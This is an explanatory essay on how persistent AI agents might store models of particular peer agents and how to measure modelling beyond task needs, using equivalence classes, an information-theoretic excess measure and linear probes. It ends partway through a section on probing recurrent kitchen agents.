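# Do persistent AI agents model particular peers more than their tasks require, and how can this be measured?

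## What is a peer model, and where can a persistent agent keep one?

A persistent agent is an AI system that acts over many sessions and carries stored information between them. Developers often run several such agents together, so each one repeatedly deals with the same few others. These are its peers if it can tell them apart. Over time, the agent may build a peer model, which is stored or internal information about one particular peer that changes what the agent predicts or does.

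In a hypothetical case, a software company runs six agents on its help desk. One drafts replies to customers and may ask any of the other five for a second opinion before sending a reply. It spreads these requests about evenly in the first week, but by the fifth week close to half go to one peer, agent D.

An agent might keep choosing a particular peer, D, for several reasons. D may be useful, because it can open the billing records and drafts improve after D has read them. D may only be familiar, because the agent happened to ask D first, so its notes hold more about D than about anyone else and D's name comes up whenever the agent looks for someone to ask. D may belong to a type that the agent tends to pick, such as agents that write short, confident replies, in which case any other agent of that type would have served as well. Or the agent may prefer D, and would keep choosing D over another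 agent that was just as useful, just as familiar and of the same type. Only this last tendency counts as a relational preference.

These explanations can all be true at once, and they reinforce one another. A useful peer gets more requests, more requests leave more notes, and more notes make the peer more familiar. Chance also plays a part. If the agent sent fifty requests to five peers at random, each would get ten on average, but the busiest would typically get thirteen or fourteen. Chance could therefore explain a modest lead, but it is very unlikely to explain one peer getting half of all requests.

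### How an agent persists when its model stays the same

A language model is a neural network that reads text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces, and in ordinary use those numbers stay as they are. An agent is such a model plus software that feeds it observations, carries out the actions it produces and then calls it again. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, write the agent's choice as

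$$a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q)$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $o_t$ is what the agent observes (including whatever part of the past conversation it can see), $m_t$ is what the software has fetched from memory, and $Q$ is the task. The policy $\pi$ contains the model and its weights. The formula is simple, but it narrows the search. If $\pi$ and $Q$ are the same in week five as in week one, then a new way of treating D must enter through the observations or the memory, or else come from the randomness with which models pick their words.

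This scheme has three memory operations. Formation selects what is worth saving from each step. Evolution merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes entries that seem useless. Retrieval selects the entries given to the model at the next step. An agent can therefore store a great deal about D and act on none of it, if retrieval never selects those entries.

Ada, the main agent in *Measuring What Persists* (2026), runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, but all of its persistence comes from outside the model. At every call, software assembles a text that includes a compressed statement of Ada's identity and relevant records from earlier sessions. The full identity document sets out eleven values and a sentence whose wording never changes. Since the model's weights store none of this, a developer could in principle replace the model with a different one.

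*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes fifty agents that are built in a similar way and interact with one another. Each has a fixed prompt describing its persona and a memory that it writes for itself. When a notification arrives, or after thirty minutes without activity, the software wakes the agent, which can then read its messages, reply, approach another agent, write to its memory or stop. Without a setup of this kind, according to *Synergy* (2026), every counterpart is a stranger and every relationship ends with the session.

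### Four places for information about a peer

Surveys of agent memory classify it in different ways. Hu and colleagues distinguish memory in explicit units outside the model, memory in its weights and memory in its internal states. *Learning to Remember* (2026) groups the weights and internal states together as "parametric" memory because both are inside the model and are hard to inspect and edit. Separating them is useful for questions about peers, because memory in the weights can last for years, while memory in the internal states is usually lost when the session ends. It also helps to divide storage outside the model into text that the model reads and numbers that only other software uses.

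An agent can keep a peer model in its **weights**, which store information through training. The company could train its model further on transcripts of past work with D, after which the agent might anticipate D's habits without notes. The information would last until someone retrained or replaced the model, but it would be hard to locate. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with the question "where exactly in the weights is the user's birthday stored?" Methods for removing a single fact are still immature, and adding one requires another round of training, so most deployed agents keep their memories elsewhere. Adapters are a partial exception. Developers train and attach these small modules while keeping the main network frozen, so an operator can remove an adapter and the information it holds.

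Weights are also an odd place to keep a peer model because every agent that runs on them shares it. If all six help-desk agents run on the same weights, training those weights on one agent's dealings with D gives all six, including D itself, the same knowledge of D.

An agent could keep a peer model in its internal activity during a session. As the underlying language model reads, it computes many numbers, called activations, for each token. It stores some of them in a key-value cache so that it can use them when processing later tokens without recomputing them. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) treats this cache as the main physical form of a language model's working memory. A few exchanges with D could leave a trace in the cache, such as a rough estimate of D's reliability that the agent never states.

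Because people can't read such a trace by eye, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recover a property such as a partner's skill from the activations. The trace normally disappears when the session ends, although Hu and colleagues describe systems that save caches and reuse them later. Clearing the cache deletes the trace, but if the agent's notes about D survive, much the same activity may form again when the model next reads them.

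An agent can keep a peer model in **notes and profiles that it writes**. A profile of D might record that D has billing access, is slow on Mondays and has been wrong about refunds twice. Hu and colleagues include other agents' capabilities among the facts that this kind of memory holds. The text lasts until the agent or a person changes it, and anyone with access can read it, correct it, delete it or give it to another agent.

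That makes notes the easiest of the four to study, but it is also easy to read too much into them. A line about D is a peer model only when it changes a prediction or an action, so a line that retrieval never selects is just a record. Erasing what the notes hold about D is also harder than it looks, because the evolution step merges entries. Someone could delete every line under D's name and still leave a general rule, "check refund amounts twice", that the agent drew entirely from D's mistakes.

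**Statistics kept by software outside the model.** An agent can consult D more and more while its language model holds no record of how D has performed. Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, built a system called PeerMem in which this can happen. Six agents answer questions, and a separate routine decides whose answer each agent will read before revising its own. For every ordered pair of a selecting agent $i$ and a candidate $j$, the routine keeps a nine-by-nine matrix $A_{ij}$, a list of nine numbers $b_{ij}$, a count of past selections and the average reward that followed them. It describes each possible choice by nine features $x$, among them how much the two agents' answers differ and how well this pairing has paid off before. Then it computes a score by a standard method named LinUCB:

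$$\text{score}_{ij} = x^\top A_{ij}^{-1} b_{ij} + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_{ij}^{-1} x}$$

The first term is the reward the routine predicts from experience with this pair. The second is an uncertainty bonus, which is large when the pair has little relevant history, so that the routine also tries peers it has rarely selected. The routine selects the candidate with the highest score and updates that pair's record after the reader revises its answer.

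Such a record lasts as long as the file does. An operator can print it, reset it to its starting values or load it under another peer's identifier, and Chu and colleagues compare agents that start with empty, correctly matched and shuffled records. The numbers are fully visible, but they are only a forecast of reward and don't describe D's aims or character. They still count as a peer model because they change what the agent does. But the routine selects without calling the language model, so a researcher who probed only the language model's activations could miss a strong peer model elsewhere in the agent.

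### Recognising a peer, modelling it and preferring it

Saying that the help-desk agent "knows" D is too broad. The smallest claim is that the agent recognises D, meaning that the agent, or the software around it, can tell that today's D is the same peer as last week's D and is not C. A name at the head of a message is enough for that. Evidence that the agent recognises D by D's manner has to come from messages without the name.

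The agent models D, rather than just recognising D, only if information tied to D affects its predictions or actions. For instance, it might expect D to be right about billing but double-check what D writes about refunds. An agent that recognised all five peers perfectly but treated them all alike would have no peer models in this sense. The natural test is to change what the agent has stored about D, keep the task the same, and see whether its predictions or actions change.

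Preference concerns choice, so a detailed model of a peer is poor evidence that the agent prefers it. The longest profile in the agent's notes may well describe the peer that makes the most mistakes, since the agent has reason to record mistakes. Frequent choice doesn't establish a preference either. If the agent has learned that D is the best source on billing, that is enough to explain why it asks D about billing. Evidence of preference has to come from choices between D and an alternative that matches it in usefulness, type and familiarity, and arranging such choices is much harder than counting messages.

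Some or all of what the agent holds about D may belong to the task-necessary model, which is the least information about a partner that lets the agent do as well as it would with full information. Anything beyond that is excess modelling, and an agent could do a lot of it even for a peer it never chooses.

### What makes it the same peer?

So far we have assumed that D stays the same peer over time. This assumption rarely causes trouble with people, because a person's name, body and memories normally stay together. But a software agent's name, weights and memory can each stay or change separately, which gives eight combinations. For example, the company could move D to a newer model but keep its name and notes, wipe the notes and keep the rest, or start a second copy from D's saved state and call it F. The result is plainly the same peer if name, weights and memory all stay, and plainly a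 stranger if they all change, but people could argue about the other six combinations.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note that a court that wants to penalise a harmful AI system must first work out which one it was. This is difficult because a copy may include only the weights, the weights and the instructions, or the entire conversation so far, and an agent's parts may be replaced one at a time until none of the originals remain. They propose looking for a stable, coherent set of goals, but concede that goals are hard to observe, since two instances can behave alike while pursuing different ends.

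The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ties the thing one talks to to a thread of conversational memory rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. On that view, wiping D's notes seems to replace D with a different peer, and sharing D's weights does not make another agent D. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) is more cautious. It says that memory, behaviour and goals can all contribute to an artificial agent's identity, and that we should not assume in advance that any one of them is enough. *The Artificial Self*, an essay on how AI systems represent themselves, lists boundaries of identity that range from a single conversation to a whole lineage of models.

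An experimenter does not have to settle this, but does have to state which parts stayed fixed. The weights are often the least informative of these. In PeerMem's main experiment, all six agents in a run use the same model and prompts, so the peers differ only in their identifiers and the passage of text each has to work from. In the main set-up of Alisch and colleagues, all fifty agents also share one model but differ in persona and memory. Differences in model therefore cannot explain why one of these agents favours one peer over another.

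The same separability allows experiments that researchers can't run on human friendships. Alisch and colleagues can freeze an agent's complete state, copy it, and put one agent's persona or memory into another. In the help desk example, researchers could move D's memory to F and leave D's name where it was. If the agent still sends its requests to the peer named D, it has been choosing by name. If it sends them to F instead, it has been responding to something in what D remembered, possibly including D's history with this agent.

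## How much about a partner does a task require an agent to know?

In a hypothetical kitchen, an agent makes soup with one partner at a time and assigns that partner one of two subtasks, preparing ingredients or serving. It meets four partners, W, X, Y and Z, equally often. W and X are best assigned to preparing, and Y and Z to serving. When a partner arrives, the agent has to know which subtask to assign, but it doesn't have to know whether the partner is W or X, because it would assign either of them to preparing. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained agents in a richer kitchen of this kind, based on the cooking game Overcooked.

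A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may face. Two partners are equivalent for a task if the agent's best policy is the same with both, and equivalent partners form a class. The agent needs to know only the partner's class to do as well as a fully informed agent, so the class is the task-necessary model. On the help desk, for example, peer C might get dates wrong and peer E might get amounts wrong. If the best response to both is to check every figure against the customer's record, the task does not require the agent to tell C from E.

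Ties complicate this a little. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) compare sets of near-optimal actions instead of single best ones, and note that where two sets overlap, one shared action may work in both cases. But suppose one partner does well at jobs 1 and 2, another at 2 and 3, and a third at 1 and 3. Any two of them have a job in common, but no job suits all three, so the agent must make some distinction between them, though it can choose which. The kitchen has no ties, so the classes are exactly what the agent needs in that case.

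### Grouping partners by what they will do

The idea of sorting partners into classes comes from research on planning under uncertainty. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent can't directly see what state the world is in. Each action changes the state with certain probabilities and brings a reward and an imperfect observation. The agent keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state, and its best policy maps beliefs to actions. In the standard example, there is a tiger behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen for growls, which sometimes seem to come from the wrong door.

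An ordinary POMDP treats any other agent as noise in the environment. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011), which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi first published in 2005, extended POMDPs to interactive POMDPs, where the hidden state includes models of the other agent. In the two-agent tiger problem, the other agent can also open doors, and whenever a door opens, the tiger moves behind a random door. The first agent therefore has to estimate what the second has done, which depends on what the second believes. A belief can be any number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many candidate models of the second agent.

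Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006), in *Exact solutions of interactive POMDPs using behavioral equivalence*, made the problem finite by grouping models that predict the same behaviour. Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, give the definition: two models $m$ and $m'$ of the other agent are behaviourally equivalent if

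$$\text{OPT}(m) = \text{OPT}(m')$$

where OPT is the solution of the model, the full plan that an agent of that description would follow. In one of their examples, an agent that puts the chance of a tiger on the left at 1 per cent has the same plan as one that puts it at 5 per cent. Both listen once, and both open the left door if the growl comes from the right. An agent at 50 per cent also starts by listening, but after the same growl it listens again. The first two models belong together and the third does not. Zeng and Doshi prove that the planner can keep one model from each class, give it the class's whole probability, and arrive at the same solution as before.

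This is close to what the kitchen needs, but it groups partners by what they will do. The task-necessary model depends on how the agent should respond, and partners who behave differently can call for the same response. Pynadath and Marsella (2007), in *Minimal Mental Models*, took the agent's response into account in a simulated schoolyard. A bully decides whether to pick on a victim based on how he expects the teacher to punish the bullying. The teacher is defined by three weights, one for each student's welfare. Varying the weights in steps of 0.1 gives 66 possible teachers, and Pynadath and Marsella tested each one with 66 types of bully.

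Grouping teachers by behaviour left each bully with only four or five to tell apart. Grouping them by utility, the measure of how much an agent values an outcome, left between two and four. Under this method, a bully can drop a candidate teacher if he would lose nothing by mistaking her for another that he keeps. For instance, if the onlooking student laughs whatever the teacher does, the bully has no reason to care whether she punishes the onlooker. Seven of the 66 types of bully needed only one model of the teacher if they accepted a 10 per cent loss of expected utility, so they could stop modelling her altogether.

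Utility equivalence is the closest earlier concept to the task-necessary model. By this criterion, how much an agent needs to know about a given teacher depends on the agent, because different bullies needed different numbers of models for the same set of teachers.

### Models that give the same values

Research on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, arrived at a similar principle. Some of these agents plan using a learned model of their environment, which developers usually train to predict what happens next as accurately as possible, regardless of how the agent will use the predictions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a model with limited capacity should devote it to what the agent will use in planning.

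Their definition rests on a standard calculation, the Bellman operator. Let $v$ be a function that estimates how good each state is. For a policy $\pi$, the operator improves the estimate for state $s$:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\right]$$

Here $A$ is the action that $\pi$ selects, $r$ is the immediate reward, $S'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Repeating the update leads to the true value of following $\pi$. An agent with a learned model computes the update using the model's predictions of $r$ and $S'$. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

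Suppose a partner in the kitchen sets finished bowls down on the left or the right counter. If every function in the set assigns both outcomes the same value, a model that always predicts the left counter gives the same updates as one that predicts each counter half the time, so the model does not need to capture the partner's habit. If we add a function that assigns them different values, perhaps because the next recipe starts at the left counter, the two models are no longer equivalent.

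Grimm and colleagues show that adding policies and functions can only shrink the class of equivalent models, and they bound how fast. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and known rewards, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave at most

$$|S|\,(|S||A| - mk)$$

dimensions in which models can differ. For ten states and four actions, four policies and five functions leave at most 200. With four policies and ten functions none are left, and only the perfect model passes. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, repeats the attraction of the principle, which is that a model can disregard whatever in the environment is unrelated to the task.

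### What good performance forces an agent to remember

Equivalence classes give the least an agent could know about a partner and still do the task. Recent theorems address whether an agent that performs well must actually hold that much information. Yamin and colleagues consider an agent that acts in one of several "domains" without being told which. A partner can count as the domain if its behavior is fixed and nothing in the visible state reveals its identity. Their theorem covers pairs of domains in which any near-optimal agent is likely to reach the same visible state, but no action there is good in both domains. An agent that is near-optimal in both must have a different memory in each when it reaches that state.

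The theorem also says how different. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ be the most the agent falls short of the optimum, $\rho$ the least probability of reaching the shared state, $\gamma^t$ the discount by the time it gets there and $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ the cost of a wrong action. For each domain, compute

$$\eta = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}}{\rho\,\gamma^{t}\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}$$

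The distance between the two distributions of memories is at least 1 minus the sum of the two values of $\eta$, on a scale where 0 means they are identical and 1 means they never overlap. Suppose a wrong assignment in the kitchen loses 1 unit, the agent falls at most 0.1 units short, and $\rho$ and $\gamma^t$ are both 0.9. Each $\eta$ is then about 0.12, so the distributions for W and Y must be at least 0.75 apart. The theorem sets no minimum distance between those for W and X, since the same action is right for both.

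Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reaches a compatible result for agents that only do well on average. He reduces prediction to bets between two complementary outcomes. If the better bet wins with probability $\tfrac12 + m$ and the agent picks the worse one with probability $w$, then the share of the achievable success that it gives up is

$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

Suppose an agent's win rate on a set of bets is 5 per cent below the best possible. If the better side wins 80 per cent of the time, the agent can be choosing wrongly at most about 7 per cent of the time, so it must be able to tell which side is better. If the better side wins only 52 per cent of the time, the agent could be choosing wrongly 65 per cent of the time. Good performance therefore requires an agent to make the distinctions that matter a lot, but small ones are optional. Nayebi adds that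 no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction its goals never test.

None of this sets an upper limit. An agent may satisfy all these theorems and also remember what W said last Tuesday.

### A measure of the excess

Information theory gives a way to count what lies above the minimum. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Let $P$ be the partner's identity, $T$ its task-relevant class, and $M$ whatever the agent has in memory when it must act. Excess modelling is

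$$I(M; P \mid T) = H(P \mid T) - H(P \mid M, T)$$

$H$ is uncertainty in bits. The first term is an observer's uncertainty about who the partner is when the observer knows only the partner's class. The second is the uncertainty that remains after the observer also reads the agent's memory. The difference is how much information the memory adds about the partner's identity.

In the kitchen, identifying one of four equally frequent partners takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The class takes 1, because there are two classes and each turns up half the time. A memory that identifies the partner exactly therefore holds $1 - 0 = 1$ excess bit. Because the identity determines the class, the total always splits cleanly:

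$$I(M;P) = I(M;T) + I(M;P \mid T)$$

| What the memory contains | Bits about the class | Excess bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the partner | 0 | 0 |
| The right subtask | 1 | 0 |
| The right subtask, and a guess at the partner that is right three times in four | 1 | 0.19 |
| The partner's identity | 1 | 1 |
| Which counter the partner uses (W and Y left, X and Z right) | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows why the total is split. The task requires one bit about the partner, and the memory in that row holds one bit, but a different one. The agent would assign subtasks no better than chance, and everything it knew about its partner would be excess.

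In the formula, $M$ has to be what the agent has available while dealing with this partner, such as the notes its software has just retrieved. A file that holds all four profiles is the same whoever the partner is, so on its own it carries no information about which partner is present. If each retrieved note begins with the partner's name, the memory identifies the partner perfectly, but so did the name on the message that triggered the retrieval. An experimenter would have to remove the names or count only the information the memory adds to them.

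The measure averages over encounters, so rare partners add little to it. Distinguishing a partner that appears once in a thousand sessions from the others adds only about 0.01 bits, however closely the agent has studied it. Once a memory identifies W, storing more about W cannot raise the figure, so a ten-page profile scores the same as a one-letter label. The measure shows whether an agent distinguishes partners it could treat alike, but not how much detail it keeps about each. Measuring that detail would require replacing $P$ with facts that can vary, such as the partner's current speed or the last thing it said.

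### Tasks that have not come up yet

One objection is that the agent doesn't know what it will have to do next month. Pynadath and Marsella give the example of a teacher who keeps track of which students dislike each other because it helps her keep order. If she is also planning a picnic, it becomes useful to know who prefers pizza to hamburgers, which would have seemed unnecessary before the picnic came up.

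*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* repairs a theorem by Conant and Ashby, who claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. In the repaired version, an agent receives some information, chooses what to keep, and learns only later which "game" it has to play. If the possible games are varied enough that any difference in what the agent should believe about the system would matter in at least one of them, the smallest memory that allows optimal play holds everything the early information implied about the system.

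Suppose the rota gains a third subtask, washing up, which W and Y do well and X and Z do badly. The agent should now treat all four partners differently, so the task-necessary model grows from 1 bit to 2. The memory that previously held an excess bit now holds none, although its contents haven't changed.

To meet this objection, the experimenter can define $T$ for a stated distribution of tasks and a stated time horizon. The second bit is then excess exactly when the distribution leaves out washing up. How often a task comes up also matters. Suppose washing up is one task in a hundred, and misjudging the partner wastes two minutes. An agent that can't tell who is good at it will guess wrong half the time and lose an average of 0.01 minutes per task, which is ten minutes over a thousand tasks but six seconds over ten. Like Pynadath and Marsella, the experimenter can choose a loss small enough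 to ignore, and treat partners as equivalent if confusing them loses less than that.

The horizon can matter even when the tasks look the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the behaviour of an agent that succeeds at long sequences of sub-goals contains an estimate of how its environment responds to each action. For an agent that performs optimally on all goals of up to $n$ sub-goals, the error in a probability $P$ is at most

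$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{n-1}}$$

For an event with a probability of one half, 51 sub-goals are enough to estimate that probability to within 0.1, and 201 are enough to estimate it to within 0.05. An agent that is optimal only for the next step doesn't need a usable estimate, though it still has to pick the right action. If we treat the partner, W, as part of the environment, an agent that must coordinate with W through a long recipe needs to know much more about W than one that hands over a single job.

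This leaves open who chooses the distribution of tasks. If it is wide enough, nothing an agent knows can be excess, because, as Grimm and colleagues showed, only the perfect model passes once the set of uses is rich enough. The experimenter's list of tasks may also differ from the tasks that shaped the agent. A language model used in the kitchen task has been trained on a vast range of text, where telling individuals apart is often useful. Its extra bit about W may therefore be excess for making soup but still sensible to keep in general. The figure for excess is meaningful only alongside the list of tasks, which the experimenter should fix before looking at the agent's memory.

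### When storing is cheaper than selecting

It can be reasonable for an agent to keep more information about its partners than the task requires. Finding out which partners are equivalent means working out the best policy with each of them, which can take more computation than keeping the records. Zeng and Doshi acknowledge that finding exact equivalence classes requires solving every candidate model first, and they use approximations to avoid this. Pynadath and Marsella's utility test takes even more computation because it also computes the agent's own best response for every comparison.

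In planners of this kind, though, storage also takes substantial resources, because each distinction the planner keeps now multiplies later. In the two-agent tiger problem, the other agent may receive any of six observations after its action, so one model of it can become six at the next step and 216 after three. For an agent that appends text to a file, disk space costs almost nothing, and the main demand on resources is reading the text back.

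With a fixed horizon, we can compare token use. Suppose unsorted notes on a partner add 1,000 tokens to each session, while working out the partner's class takes 50,000 tokens once. Over 20 sessions the notes use only 20,000 tokens, but over 200 sessions they use 200,000, which makes working out the class worthwhile. The excess bits are the same in both cases because the formula measures what an agent holds. Whether the agent would do better to hold less is a separate calculation.

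This objection does make a positive result less informative. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* lists among its conditions that storing information takes resources, and when it takes none, the argument gives no reason to expect a minimal memory. An agent that saves everything will have excess information about its partners, but also about ticket numbers, the wording of error messages and the order in which the onions arrived, so finding some excess about W is unremarkable. It would be more interesting to find that the agent kept more about its partners than about other things that mattered equally little to its tasks and took as many resources to store. The definition doesn't include that comparison, which is hard to make fairly because there is no natural way to match facts about partners with other facts.

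### Learning a policy takes more than following it

An agent that has learned whom to ask for what needs only the classes, but it needs more while it is still learning. On its first day in the kitchen, the agent has no classes, so it has to try each of the four partners at both subtasks and keep eight running averages, one for each partner and subtask. It must keep W's results separate from X's because it can't yet know that they will be alike.

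Utility equivalence and value equivalence differ in the same way. Suppose W takes two minutes to prepare ingredients and six to serve, while X takes three and four. The best policy assigns preparing to both, so an agent can treat them as equivalent and still act well. But an agent that plans by comparing policies also predicts what happens if it assigns them serving, where W takes two minutes longer than X. Value equivalence, as Grimm and colleagues define it, requires a model to give correct updates for every policy in the set, including those that the agent considers and rejects.

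Starting the horizon at the first meeting solves most of this problem. The best policy over the whole horizon then includes the trials and the record-keeping, and the model the task requires changes as the agent learns. Separate tallies for W and X count as necessary in the first week. By the twentieth week, those tallies count as excess if more results could no longer change any assignment.

It is hard to say when an agent has finished learning about a partner. A developer may update W overnight and make it slow at preparing, and an agent that has kept a record of W itself is likely to notice sooner than one that remembers only W's class. If the stated conditions include such changes, the agent will always need some of the old detail. This could justify the PeerMem routine, which keeps a separate record for every pair of agents. But an experimenter rarely knows how often the agent should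 expect its partners to change, and a high enough rate of change would justify keeping almost any record.

### Why excess information is not a preference

Suppose that an agent passes all these tests, and its memory separates W from X although no task in the distribution or the horizon requires it. The bit that separates them does not show that the agent takes a special interest in W. Pynadath and Marsella describe an agent by its beliefs, its available actions and its utility function. Models of other agents are part of its beliefs, so the agent can add to them without changing what it values. If W and X lead to equally good outcomes, its utility function gives it no reason to prefer one to the other.

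The theorems about what agents must learn support the same conclusion. Richens and colleagues define the environment without any reward, so the model they extract from an agent's behaviour contains no goal. They contrast their method, which derives the model from a policy and a goal, with planning, which derives a policy from a goal and a model, and inverse reinforcement learning, which derives the goal from a policy and a model. An agent cannot derive a goal from a model alone, however fully it knows W.

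An agent can't favour W over X unless it can tell them apart, either from memory or from what is in plain view. If an experimenter hides the names and finds no excess information, that rules out a preference for W in that setting. Excess information makes a preference possible, but the agent could equally have it because storage takes few resources or because nobody deleted old tallies.

The classes have to come from the reward that the task sets, which the experimenter knows, and not from whatever the agent may turn out to value. Pynadath and Marsella allow that an agent may care directly about another agent's mental state. For example, a teacher may prefer that her students like her rather than fear her, even if they obey perfectly either way. Similarly, an agent that valued working with W in particular would need to know which partner was W to get what it valued. If we measured against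 the agent's own utility, the extra bit would count as necessary, and a real preference for W would make the excess disappear.

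## What do agents' internal states contain about their partners?

To measure excess modelling, an experimenter has to find out what an agent's memory holds about its partner. When that memory is a neural network's internal state, researchers usually do this with a linear probe.

### How a linear probe works

The method fits in one equation, which *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives as

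$$\text{logits} = Wh + b$$

Here $h$ is the internal state, $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ is a list of offsets. The logits are scores, one for each possible answer, and the probe's answer is the one with the highest score.

Suppose an agent in the kitchen had an internal state of just two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and we wanted to know whether they reveal the partner's speed. We would let the agent work with many partners whose speeds we know, save its state from each session and label the state "fast" or "slow". Keeping the agent's own weights frozen, we would then use a standard procedure to fit a probe, which here is a weighted sum meant to be high for fast partners and low for slow ones. The probe might be $2h_1 - h_2 - 0.5$, with a positive score meaning "fast". A state of (0.9, 0.2) scores 1.1, which means "fast", and a state of (0.3, 0.6) scores −0.5, which means "slow". Finally,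 we would measure the probe's accuracy on sessions kept out of the fitting, because real states have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and with that many weights a probe can match almost any labels on the sessions used to fit it.

The probe is restricted to a weighted sum because a more flexible classifier might work out the answer itself. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a language model on written records of chess games and then probed it for the position of the pieces. That position is not a linear function of the list of moves. Since a linear probe gave the right contents for 99.6 per cent of squares, the model itself must have done most of the computation needed to track the board.

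A failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing, because the model may represent it in terms other than the probe's labels. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-examines several published probes, including some for a model trained on the board game Othello. A linear probe for whether each square is black, white or empty has an accuracy of 0.74. With the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", the accuracy is 0.99, because the model represents the squares relative to the player whose turn it is. A probe for "this is partner W" could fail in the same way on an agent that represents W as "slower than me".

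### A network built to model other agents

Some researchers built networks specifically to model other agents. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained an observer network, ToMnet, to watch agents move around small grids and predict what they will do next. One part of ToMnet condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers, the character embedding. Another estimates the agent's state of mind from the current episode, and a third uses both to make predictions. The researchers call what the trained weights encode about agents in general ToMnet's "general theory of mind", and the embedding its "agent-specific theory of mind".

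In the simplest test, each agent moved at random, with its own fixed probabilities for five actions. ToMnet saw one move from each of up to ten past episodes. Its predictions came close to the best possible statistical inference, and its embeddings grouped the agents by the action each had taken most often. The embeddings were "agent-specific" only in the sense that they reflected each agent's recorded behaviour. ToMnet received no identifiers, so two agents with the same recorded behaviour would get the same embedding.

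ToMnet also had a place reserved for this information, and it was trained to predict others. Some recent systems take the same approach. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses correct labels supplied by the game Overcooked to train a separate network to recognise a partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion. Neither network shows whether an agent would model its partners without being trained to.

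### An agent trained only to make soup

Mon-Williams and colleagues removed both the reserved place and the reward for prediction. Their agent is a recurrent network, so at each step it combines its current view of the kitchen with a hidden state of 128 numbers left over from the previous step. This hidden state is its only memory. The agent was rewarded for delivering soups and, temporarily early in training, for putting onions in the pot and cooking them.

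Every partner used the same two pre-trained networks, one for preparing ingredients and one for serving. Partners differed only in how many time steps they had to wait between actions on each subtask. The waits were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps in training and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 in testing. The agent had an extra action that let it set the partner's subtask at any moment. Its own wait was two steps. With a shorter wait, the agent learned a policy that ignored the partner, and with a longer one, it struggled to learn a good policy.

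Across five small kitchens, this agent made more soup than a memoryless network and more than a recurrent network trained with a single partner. It also assigned the work better, having partners spend more time preparing when their advantage at preparing over serving was larger.

In a second experiment, the partner could change in the middle of an episode. During training, it changed at a random moment in half the episodes. Halfway through each 600-step test episode, a partner that was fast at serving replaced one that was fast at preparing, and the agent's memory was not reset. Soup production recovered after the change, and the agent switched from having its partner mostly prepare to having it mostly serve.

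The hidden states changed too. Mon-Williams and colleagues plotted them using UMAP, a method that reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions. Before the switch, the states lay roughly where they did in episodes where the partner was of the first kind throughout. Afterwards, they moved to where they lay when the partner was of the second kind throughout.

UMAP maps can mislead. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) maps a language model's activations for written profiles of users, and the profiles form well-separated groups. But the clusters in the activations followed the wording of the profiles, and for 1,500 of the users they matched the genres each user had reviewed most no better than chance. The kitchen maps are stronger evidence, because the agent's behaviour changed along with its hidden states.

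Even so, the switch shows only that the agent kept track of its partner's abilities. It doesn't show that the agent noticed a new partner, because the agent would have seen exactly the same thing if the original partner had suddenly swapped its two speeds.

A third experiment used "blind" agents, which saw only their own square, the direction they faced and what they were holding. Their partners always prepared ingredients, so there was no subtask to assign, but some partners acted at random much more often than others. With six new partners, the blind agents averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent network trained with one partner and 1.08 for a memoryless network.

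The memoryless network's low score is weak evidence about partner modelling, since an agent that can neither see nor remember the pot will cook badly with any partner. The comparison with the single-partner network is more relevant, but varied training could also have taught the blind agents a routine that works fairly well with any partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that these agents developed internal models of their partners, but they infer this from performance, not from a probe of the hidden states.

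### What the hidden state held when the agent had no control

For their central result, Mon-Williams and colleagues probed three of the sighted recurrent agents. They ran each agent with 46 partners, 20 times per partner, in each of the five kitchens. For a series of moments $t$, they averaged the agent's hidden states up to $t$ and trained a probe to predict the partner's speed at one subtask from that average. They fitted each probe on 16 of the 20 runs with each partner and tested it on the other four, so every partner in the test also appeared in the probe's training data.

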